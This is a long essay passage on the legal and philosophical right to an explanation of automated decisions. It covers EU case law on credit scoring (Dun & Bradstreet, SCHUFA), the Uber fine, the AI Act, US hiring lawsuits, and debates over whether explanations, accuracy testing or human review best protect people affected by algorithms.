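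The trivia players often deferred too. In about half of the cases they had no answer or little confidence in it, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was right in 73% of these cases. The players' own knowledge still helped, since final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 78% for a hypothetical team that always picked the better of its two AIs. However, the tournament questions suited a mixed team, because their writers had chosen topics on which people and AI have different weaknesses.

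Deferring to the AI is the better policy only when its advantage is large and the person has no important information that it lacks. An explanation of a single answer can't show whether these conditions hold. The person needs a record of how often the AI has been right about similar cases, and how often people have been right when they overruled it. Anyone can compile such a record for car prices from completed sales, but a record for bail or hiring would leave out jailed defendants and rejected applicants.

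## The legal right to an explanation

Most of the law on explanations protects the person affected by a decision, rather than the decision maker, whom most experiments study. In the European Union, that person's rights come mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR included a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question.

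### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

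The agency had told CK little that was useful. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had reached the opposite conclusion. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR, and that decision became final. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it thought the agency had already done enough, even though the agency had sent CK nothing new.

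CK sued again to have the decision enforced. The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to hand over, and the expert listed four things:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, such as a range of ages that all count equally

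The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, to check whether the agency's account was true. In 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK won her case.

### The dispute over the GDPR's wording

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, where a law authorises it, or where the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision, and have a human intervene. That list does not mention an explanation. The word appears only in recital 71,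 part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no duties by itself.

Article 15 lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Sceptics, including Wachter and Mittelstadt, took this to mean a general description of the system, and argued that lawmakers had deliberately left explanations of individual decisions out of the binding text. Other scholars, such as Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, replied that information is hardly meaningful if a person can't use it to exercise her rights.

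The CJEU's interpretation was close to that of Selbst and Powles. The court first compared translations of "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be useful, relevant and important. They also cited Article 12, which requires companies to answer such requests concisely and in plain language.

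The CJEU gave the most weight to the purpose of Article 15. A person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively use the right to contest it. The court therefore concluded that the article provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached about the person concerned.

### What the company has to explain

A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and show the person which of their data the company used.

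To explain an automated decision, a company must do more than hand over its algorithm. The CJEU held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a concise or intelligible explanation. A company also cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain.

The objection was to complex formulas, but the invented company that scores job applicants has a formula that anyone can follow. It could probably meet its duty in a few lines by printing the formula beside the applicant's own figures. A company with an interpretable model can explain a decision with much less work than one that must first find out what its model did, which gives companies a practical reason to choose simple models.

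For credit profiles like CK's, the CJEU suggested telling the person to what extent different data about them would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. The judges said only that the Vienna court could find such an explanation sufficient, and did not make it a general standard.

CK also wanted to know whether the agency was telling the truth. Another part of Article 15 lets people check that the recorded data are correct by giving them access to the data themselves. CK was refused despite a very good score, and the agency has to explain how it arrived at the assessment it actually gave the phone operator. She has no automatic right to the other people's scores that the expert wanted her to see.

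### Who weighs trade secrets

If a company believes that a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person gets to see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled this out, because a country can't fix the result of the weighing in advance. The authority or court may limit the explanation but should not withhold it entirely.

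In Loomis's case, by contrast, not even the judges learned how COMPAS calculated its scores. The European procedure at least lets someone independent see the formula. It works only if that person can tell whether the formula matches the company's explanation, and the Vienna court needed an expert just to decide what to ask for.

### When a score counts as the decision

The right to an explanation under Article 15 applies only to automated decisions, and companies that sell scores used to deny that they made any. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, supplies banks with the probability that a customer will pay, and it argued that the bank makes the decision. The CJEU (2023) rejected this in *SCHUFA Holding*, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 therefore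 binds the credit bureau as well as the lender, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

Otherwise, the affected person could not have got an explanation from anyone. According to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, she could not have asked the bureau, because it would have made no decision. The lender might have had to answer her, but it generally doesn't have the information. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), now applies the same test to credit reports that an agency passes to a third party.

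Employers that rent ranking software create the same gap. The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning would extend to a software company whose rankings an employer follows closely. The applicant's right under the GDPR to an explanation of the ranking then depends on whether the hiring manager defers to it. If the manager genuinely weighs it against other evidence, there may be no automated decision to explain.

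That is difficult to establish from outside. The Dane County trial showed that a decision-maker can agree with a recommendation without relying on it. A rejected applicant or borrower can't even tell how often the manager or the bank agrees with the software, because she sees only her own refusal and has no access to the file.

### SCHUFA before Germany's top civil court

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided who has to prove that a score mattered, and how much SCHUFA must then explain. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the leading case of four. In 2023 a man received a letter with a table of all the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers about him over twelve months. SCHUFA's estimates, sent to the same bank, of the probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. The letter rated each type of data, such as past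 payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "--", but did not explain the ratings or the jump in the scores.

A higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell him, among other things, the weights of the criteria that influenced his score most. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that order and sent all four cases back to Dresden, so SCHUFA formally won. However, the written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA, as Rijo (2026) points out in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had treated SCHUFA's weights as a trade secret, but this time it rejected the general claim that explaining how SCHUFA weighs data would expose a protected algorithm.

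If a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must explain the criteria by which it rated each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. It must also explain obvious puzzles, such as the range from 2% to 22%. It doesn't have to disclose the complete formula. If a genuine trade secret is involved, the CJEU requires a court or authority to weigh the competing interests.

The Federal Court of Justice found that the Dresden court was wrong to treat it as irrelevant whether the score had actually disadvantaged the man. It held that he has a right to the explanation only if a third party relied heavily on a score that SCHUFA passed on. This would exclude the "base score", 20.22% in his case, if SCHUFA is right that it calculates this figure only for the person's own information. The Dresden court must now establish these facts.

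However, the court made the harm much easier to prove. The affected person only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that an unfavourable decision about a contract followed soon afterwards. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut this. Six higher regional courts had demanded more. Banks have a legal duty to assess customers' creditworthiness themselves, but the Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument because the duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since a bank may have refused a loan for its own reasons. But SCHUFA can get the evidence from its own customers far more easily than a rejected borrower can.

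Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but criticises the court for granting the right only after the damage is done. Someone who wants to know what the system calculates about her has to wait until a loan falls through or a landlord picks another tenant. The criticism is persuasive, because a person who plans to buy a home next year would like to learn now whether frequent credit card applications count against her. She can already ask for the data that SCHUFA holds and have mistakes corrected, because that right doesn't require an automated decision, but she can't find out how the data affect her score.

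The court also found that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of how meaningful a score is, or to evidence that the scoring model is scientifically sound. So a rejected borrower may learn how SCHUFA arrived at her score of 20% without learning how often people with that score actually repay, which she would need to know to judge whether the bank was sensible to rely on it.

The dispute concerned letters from 2023, and SCHUFA has been introducing a new score since the spring of 2026. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. Hubrig argues that the judgments will still matter, because they interpret the GDPR and so are relevant to other companies' scoring systems.

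### The fine against Uber

Article 22 prohibits some automated decisions no matter how well the company explains them. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software block drivers' accounts without human involvement, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings. They blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or a low rating, and permanently for persistently low ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

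CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, traces the case to a collective complaint filed in France in 2020 by a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, reports that 171 drivers complained and that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, which the GDPR requires companies to do without waiting for a request.

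Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, which it considers disproportionate. No court has given a final decision. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber's argument that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority has not published a total.

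A better explanation would have solved only part of the problem in this case. A driver who learned that software had blocked him because of four bad ratings would still have lost his income without anyone looking at the ratings. Conversely, the Federal Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA cases that a person can demand an explanation whether or not the automated decision was lawful.

### Loans, job applications and trials under newer EU laws

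Two newer laws give people a right to an explanation even if a human made the final decision. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 has applied since 20 November 2026, through the national laws that implement it. Article 86 of the AI Act grants a broader right.

| Law | When the right applies | Who must explain | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Whoever makes that decision, which can be a scoring company | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
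| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A credit check that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, and a review of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, with significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The organisation that uses the system | The role of the AI in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

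A borrower who relies on the directive has to prove only that automated processing was part of the credit check, not that the lender followed the score. The lender can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each refusal. But the directive covers only consumer credit, and CK's phone contract would probably fall outside it.

Article 86 covers the job applicant because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. It applies even though a manager made the final decision. The invented applicant with 7 points could ask the employer what part the software played. An adequate answer might be that it had placed her below the interview threshold, that the manager had looked only at people above it, and that the missing certificate was the main reason. The article doesn't mention weights or formulas, so the employer could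 probably leave out that the certificate was worth 4 points. An employer that rents the software may not know this anyway, because the instructions that the maker must supply need not explain each result.

Article 86 could matter more to a defendant, because a separate directive, not the GDPR, governs how authorities process data to prosecute crimes. The list of high-risk systems includes some tools that estimate the risk of reoffending for the police, and tools that help judges establish facts and apply the law. A tool that produces risk scores for sentencing would probably fall into one of these categories. If it did, the defendant could ask what role the score had played in the sentence. The judge in Loomis could have answered that question without knowing how the score was calculated.

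A pedestrian hit by an automated car has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The article applies only to the listed uses of AI, and the EU regulates cars through separate laws on vehicle safety.

It is not entirely clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list. The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets out the duties of their makers and users. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it kept its original date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the definition of those systems applies. An employer is likely to make this argument against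 an applicant who invokes the right before December 2027.

### Which explanations would satisfy these laws

None of these laws names a method such as LIME or SHAP, but the CJEU's phrase "actually applied" comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. A fluent paragraph from a chatbot could therefore meet the CJEU's requirements on style and still fall short because it does not accurately describe how the decision was made.

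The CJEU has tentatively approved counterfactual explanations, which are accurate if the company has tested them on the real model. But they may not be enough for the German judges, who want to know how SCHUFA rates each type of data and weighs the types against each other. For example, a job applicant who is told "With a certificate you would have got the interview" doesn't learn that five extra years of experience would have been worth more than the certificate.

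Feature attributions assign each input a share of the result, so they seem to match the German requirement better, but these shares are not weights. They also change with the comparison group, which neither the GDPR nor the two courts specify. A company could choose the group whose average makes its reasons look best and still report correct numbers. Courts could prevent this fairly easily by requiring the company to name the group and justify the choice.

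According to the CJEU, the GDPR right is meant to let people contest a decision, which is a harder test to meet. Freiesleben and colleagues identified three kinds of evidence a person could use to do so. The law helps if the inputs were wrong, since she can get a copy of her data and have errors corrected. If the model lacked an important fact, she can put it to a human reviewer, at least where the company relied on a contract or her consent. But none of the rights in the table lets her find out whether another, equally accurate model would have accepted her, a comparison only the company or an auditor could run.

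The standard tools provide only part of the explanation Article 86 requires. They show what the model did with its inputs, but the applicant is also entitled to know how the model's output affected the decision. Only the manager can tell her that, and the manager may not know, since nothing suggests that the people in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment noticed how the AI's reasoning had influenced them.

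An interpretable model avoids most of these difficulties because the applicant can work out every counterfactual herself, though she still wouldn't know whether the manager had followed the total.

### Lawsuits instead of explanations in the United States

US federal law requires lenders to tell rejected borrowers the main reasons for the rejection, but it doesn't generally require employers to do the same for rejected job applicants. An applicant who suspects that hiring software led to an unfair rejection has to find a law that the employer or the software company may have broken, then sue.

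Derek Mobley did this in 2023, in a federal court in California. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that employers make the decisions, much as SCHUFA had pointed to the banks. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join.

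CK could demand an explanation without alleging discrimination. Mobley had to allege it first, and he can learn how the software works only from documents that Workday must produce in the lawsuit. He may learn more from them than he would from a European explanation, since his lawyers can ask for data about thousands of other applicants. But few rejected applicants will spend years in court to get such data.

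Two job applicants sued the recruiting software company Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026. They argue that its assessments of applicants are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks for employers. If a court agrees, an employer that intends to reject someone because of such an assessment would first have to give her a copy, and she could dispute errors in it. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses what applicants and employers provide.

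A win would give applicants access to the information about them, but not necessarily to the reasons for a decision. The Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from what an agency must disclose when a person requests her file. An applicant might be able to correct an error in her employment history without ever learning how many points she had lost because of it.

State and city rules differ in whether they give the applicant anything about her own case:

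| Place | What the rule provides |
|---|---|
| Colorado, law as passed in 2024 | The principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how the AI contributed, a chance to correct data, and an appeal to a human where feasible |
| California, privacy regulations | On request, information about the logic of the system and how its output was used in her case |
| Illinois | Notice that the employer uses AI in hiring decisions |
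| New York City | Notice, and a yearly bias audit with a published summary |

Colorado's version came closest to a European right to an explanation, and in some respects went further, because it required reasons even if no one requested them. The legislature postponed it in 2025, before it took effect, and then reopened debate on its contents. California's access rule binds businesses from January 2027, but only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An applicant there will therefore face much the same question as a borrower in Germany, without the presumption that helps the borrower prove her case.

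New York City's audits compare how often hiring software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. They can reveal a bias that no applicant could detect from her own rejection, but she can't tell from them whether the software used the correct figure for her years of experience.

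## Whether an explanation is owed, and what could replace it

European lawmakers have given people a right to an explanation, and US lawmakers mostly have not. Philosophers disagree about whether decision makers owe people an explanation at all. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that they do, whether or not a machine was involved. She begins with Josef K. from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and finally execute without telling him the charge. Because he never learned the rules, he could not follow them to avoid punishment or contest the verdict.

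### Planning, correcting mistakes and having a say

Josef K. lacks what Vredenburgh calls "informed self-advocacy", which is the ability to plan your life around the rules, hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness, and have a say in what the rules are. Planning depends on accountability, because spending three years qualifying for a job makes sense only if you can expect someone to correct a mistaken rejection.

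In her account, people have a right to something if it protects an important interest that is under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and doesn't burden others too much. Self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and where others have power over them, such as courts, employers and lenders.

The obvious alternative to an explanation is evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder. He never got an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, was still able to complain to the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that she was refused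 a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. She needs to know the employer's reason before she can see what is wrong with it.

Under the kind of explanation Vredenburgh defends, decision makers would have to tell people which rules they apply, the main reasons for those rules, and what generally causes the result the rules reward. A lender would explain what makes borrowers likely to repay, instead of listing what moved one borrower's score, as a SHAP chart does. This also discourages gaming, since a borrower who follows the advice actually becomes more likely to repay.

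Knowing the general rule an algorithm follows can be enough for people to spot a mistake in their own case. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the other half. The algorithm calculates her income as $1,000 every fortnight and sends her a debt notice for benefits she was entitled to. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could recognise the error in their own notices without an explanation of their individual case.

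Many people can't use even a simple rule without help, so Vredenburgh adds a right to free expert help. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, applicants got notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

How much explanation decision makers owe depends on what they are deciding. Where they impose harm, as in criminal punishment, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. That would probably exclude a secret score like the one in Loomis's case. A single employer could give a more general explanation, because one rejection matters less. But this assumes that the next employer will judge the applicant differently. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using the same recruiting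 software rejected more than 100 of his applications. Someone in that position has a much stronger claim to know why.

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) doubt that self-advocacy can support a general right to an explanation. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and someone can check it. They argue that demanding such explanations makes decisions worse when people have to discover the criteria as they go. For example, a theatre director may cast a part well without being able to state a rule, and might choose worse if she had to follow one. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), also reject a general right, which they consider often unnecessary or unfeasible.

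The objection is somewhat persuasive for senior or creative jobs. It is less persuasive for bail, where the law already specifies the outcomes that matter, or for a company that has reduced its criteria to a points formula. Cordasco and Véliz also accept that decision makers sometimes owe people a full explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust, which apply to much of what happens in a courtroom.

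### Human decisions are opaque too

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics who demand an algorithm's inner workings hold machines to a higher standard than people. A manager who rejects an applicant might say that she had too little experience, and nobody asks what went on in the manager's brain. Zerilli and his colleagues argue that an algorithm should have to provide the same everyday kind of reason.

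People also seem to overrate how well they understand each other. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they understood how a person or an algorithm makes a certain decision, then to try to explain it, and then to rate their understanding again. Trying to explain the decision lowered the ratings more when the decision maker was human, which suggests that participants had overrated their understanding of humans more. The researchers think people imagine how they would decide themselves and assume others do the same.

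Judges are a good test because they decide thousands of similar cases. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case the magistrate either released the person on a promise to return or set an amount of money to be paid first. For each magistrate, the researchers built a small decision tree with at most five questions in a row, about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85% of the magistrate's decisions.

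That figure overstates how well the trees match the magistrates' decisions, because the researchers had first removed about 18% of the decisions, those that no good simple tree for that magistrate could match. If a tree gets all of those wrong, an 85% match drops to about 70% of the magistrate's full caseload. The researchers read the files of 100 removed cases and traced every one to an error on the form, a record from outside the county, or a detail missing from the data, such as how violent an assault had been. They treat all three as noise, but weighing the violence of an assault is the kind of individual judgment people hope for from a human judge.

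The formulas also differed between magistrates. Age was important for all 21. Being Black was among the top fifteen factors for 12 of them, which is a reason to look for bias but does not prove it. The models of two magistrates produced opposite results for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. When Manchanda and colleagues matched cases with similar recorded facts, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, and two different magistrates agreed about 55% of the time.

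The 55% agreement they describe as close to guessing is lower than chance would produce. Magistrates refused release without payment in 82.5% of all cases, and two magistrates who each refused at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. So either the magistrates refused at very different rates, or the matched cases differed from the full set of cases.

Zerilli and colleagues are therefore correct that human decisions can be opaque to the people they affect. A young defendant in Houston had no way of knowing how much might depend on which magistrate was on duty. But this is a reason to ask more of magistrates, and the right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends already applies to human officials as well as to software.

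The Harris County files also show that everyday reasons are useful. Magistrates have to write down their reasons for each decision, and the researchers used these notes to solve the odd cases. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, which a lawyer can check, unlike a magistrate's hidden formula.

There is still a case for requiring more explanation of algorithms' decisions than of people's. A company can run its software on thousands of altered applications to find out what changes the result, but nobody can test a judge this way. Vredenburgh argues that explanation requirements should be at least as strict for algorithms as for people, because explanations are easier to produce for algorithms. She is probably too optimistic about explanation tools, which can reveal very little about a model of unknown form. Her argument works better for an interpretable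 model, since anyone can read its rule.

### Proven accuracy instead of an explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher who writes about medical ethics, argues that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because their theory implied this would keep cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London would therefore judge a diagnostic system by careful tests of its results, and he warns that preferring simpler but less accurate models can lead to deaths. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that automated systems can supply the explanations people want, and would also judge the systems by their outcomes.

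This argument is strongest in medicine, where doctors can usually find out whether the patient got better. A court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done on release. A patient and her doctor also both want the right diagnosis, whereas a court may lock up a defendant to protect other people, so he has reason to want a chance to object even to a procedure that is right on average.

Testing can show that a tool works well for people like those in the test, and how often it fails, but not whether it has failed in a particular person's case. Suppose a risk score is right for 900 out of 1,000 defendants, and 20 of the 1,000 have someone else's offence on their record. If the score is right for 12 of those 20, it is right for 888 of the other 980, or 90.6%, so the faulty records barely affect the overall result of 90%. A defendant with a faulty record would have to see it, and notice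 that one of the offences isn't hers, to know that the relevant figure for her is 60%.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, answers London by looking at outcomes, as London does. An accurate tool does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person uses its output to decide. Buijsman cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman also cites an experiment in which people judging hotel reviews mostly ignored an AI that was right 86% of the time, and were themselves right only about 54% of the time.

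These results show that a tool should be tested together with its users, not just alone. They support explanations only if explanations help people use the tool better, and Buijsman concedes that current methods have shown little or no such effect. His other argument is harder to answer. A person may accept all the facts in her file and still think the conclusion doesn't follow, and she can't argue that without knowing the reasoning.

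Buijsman proposes changing the AI's role. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims with high scores, while an employee examines the rest without seeing any advice from the AI. Every refusal then comes from a person who can explain it, and hardly anyone demands an explanation when their claim is paid.

Bail could work in a similar way, and Harris County already has a version that uses a legal rule instead of AI. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county promptly releases people arrested for less serious misdemeanours, and magistrates hold hearings only for the rest. Releasing one person doesn't make it harder for the next to get out, but job applicants compete with each other. If a company has ten interview places and lets software fill eight, the other applicants compete for the remaining two, however carefully a manager reads their applications.

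### A justification instead of a technical explanation

Górski objects that a technical explanation shows how a system reached a decision, when what matters is how the decision is justified. He borrows this distinction from the philosophy of science. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law, and an argument that leads from them to the result, not to report which of her neurons fired or how her mind wandered during the hearing.

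Górski wants the same from a bank that uses a credit score: the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of reasoning that the borrower and the authorities can follow. He compares the score to expert testimony. A judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and a bank shouldn't be able to say that about its software.

The invented job applicant, whose 7 points left her three short of an interview, shows what this would add. She could not learn from the attributions or the counterfactual whether the certificate matters more for the job than a swimming badge would. Suppose the company has to justify the rejection, and writes that the job involves machinery that only certified staff may legally operate. She can check whether that is the law and whether the job involves such machinery. No employer could give a comparable justification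 for requiring the swimming badge.

But that justification would be false. An applicant with no certificate, six years of experience and band 2 on the test scores 6 + 0 + 4 = 10 and gets an interview. The company therefore treats the certificate as worth four years of experience, not as a requirement, and would have to defend that valuation. She could find out that the stated reason isn't the real one only from the formula's numerical weights, which Górski considers useless to ordinary people.

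So the applicant needs both the formula, to learn which rule the company applied, and the justification, to learn why the company thinks the rule is a good one. Vredenburgh's proposal requires decision makers to state the rule and the reasons for it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even when a model is too complicated to state, an approximate explanation can help a doctor justify a decision she made with AI.

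Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of explanation tools, constrained by expert-written rules. He acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. A subtler problem is that a program instructed to justify a refusal will generate reasons for refusing, whatever caused the decision. The rejected applicant might then receive the paragraph about machinery, written fluently and citing the correct law.

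### Explanations that make people accept a decision

A good explanation can also discourage people from appealing. In a 2026 study by researchers at two Dublin universities, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the others got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, according to ResponseSource's announcement of the study, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. Intention to appeal, also on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

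Whether this is good depends on which rulings people stop appealing. Suppose courts rule against 100 people and 20 of the rulings are wrong. The figures below are invented.

| | Right rulings appealed (of 80) | Wrong rulings appealed (of 20) | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone equally | 36 | 9 | 45 |
| Explanation that people can check | 24 | 16 | 40 |

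Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, so a court that counted only appeals would consider either a success. But the reassuring one leaves three more people with a wrong ruling they never challenge, while the checkable one brings four more of the wrong rulings before an appeal court. Researchers make the same distinction when they test decision makers. An affected person should accept right decisions and contest wrong ones, and a general rise in trust doesn't show that she is doing so.

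The published averages don't separate right rulings from wrong ones, and the participants had no case of their own to check. There is some reason to suspect that the explanations built trust by reassuring people, because feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Courts should treat people with respect in any case, but a wrong ruling can also come with a respectful letter.

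Human reviewers have a similar effect. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021) found that people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a human reviewer would close this gap. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Some participants read that the human's review had been thorough and others that it had been brief, according to NJB's notice for a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

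Adding even minimal human review eliminated the gap among white and conservative participants but only narrowed it among Black liberals. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Perceived fairness has some value of its own, since people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. But a reviewer who only glances at a wrong decision will probably leave it uncorrected, and the review gives the affected person less reason to suspect an error. Górski recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk tools contributed to discrimination against families, and the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so". Participants who remained sceptical of a brief review arguably judged it more accurately than those who were satisfied with it.

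### What each safeguard could have corrected

Explanations compete for money and attention with other safeguards, each suited to different faults. Validation compares a tool's predictions with what later happened. An audit checks many decisions for patterns, such as different treatment of men and women. In a human review, someone examines the case before or after the decision is made. On appeal, a separate body can overturn the decision.

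| Fault | Most likely to correct it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The invented shoplifter's record contains someone else's pending charge | An explanation that lists the inputs, followed by an appeal | Validation and audit, which average over many people |
| The PSA sorted defendants poorly in Dane County | Validation | Explanation, because the published arithmetic was correct |
| A hiring assistant recommends one gender in every mixed pair | Audit | An explanation given to one applicant |
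| Uber's software blocks drivers without anyone looking at the case | Human review | Explanation alone |
| A certificate earns points although the job doesn't require it | A justification, checked against how the people hired perform | Feature attributions and counterfactuals |
| An applicant's strengths appear only when someone meets her | Review by a manager who has met her | Any check limited to the software's own data |

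Validation has the advantage of not requiring anyone to complain first. But it must use local cases, and Wisconsin's judges were using COMPAS before anyone had completed a study of how well it worked there. It also requires data on outcomes, which courts and employers often lack.

An audit can help future applicants whom a biased tool would have rejected, but it can't tell an individual woman whether she would have been hired without the bias. It can also establish when an employer owes an explanation. Vredenburgh describes how this works in US discrimination law. Suppose hiring software passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% regulators use as a rule of thumb, so the employer has to justify the practice. Applicants don't need to understand the software, but someone has to collect the pass rates.

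The quality of human review depends heavily on the reviewer. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Albright suggests that reviewers may also agree with the software to avoid blame. The Harris County magistrates differed so much from each other that sending a case to a second one might well have changed the result without making it more correct.

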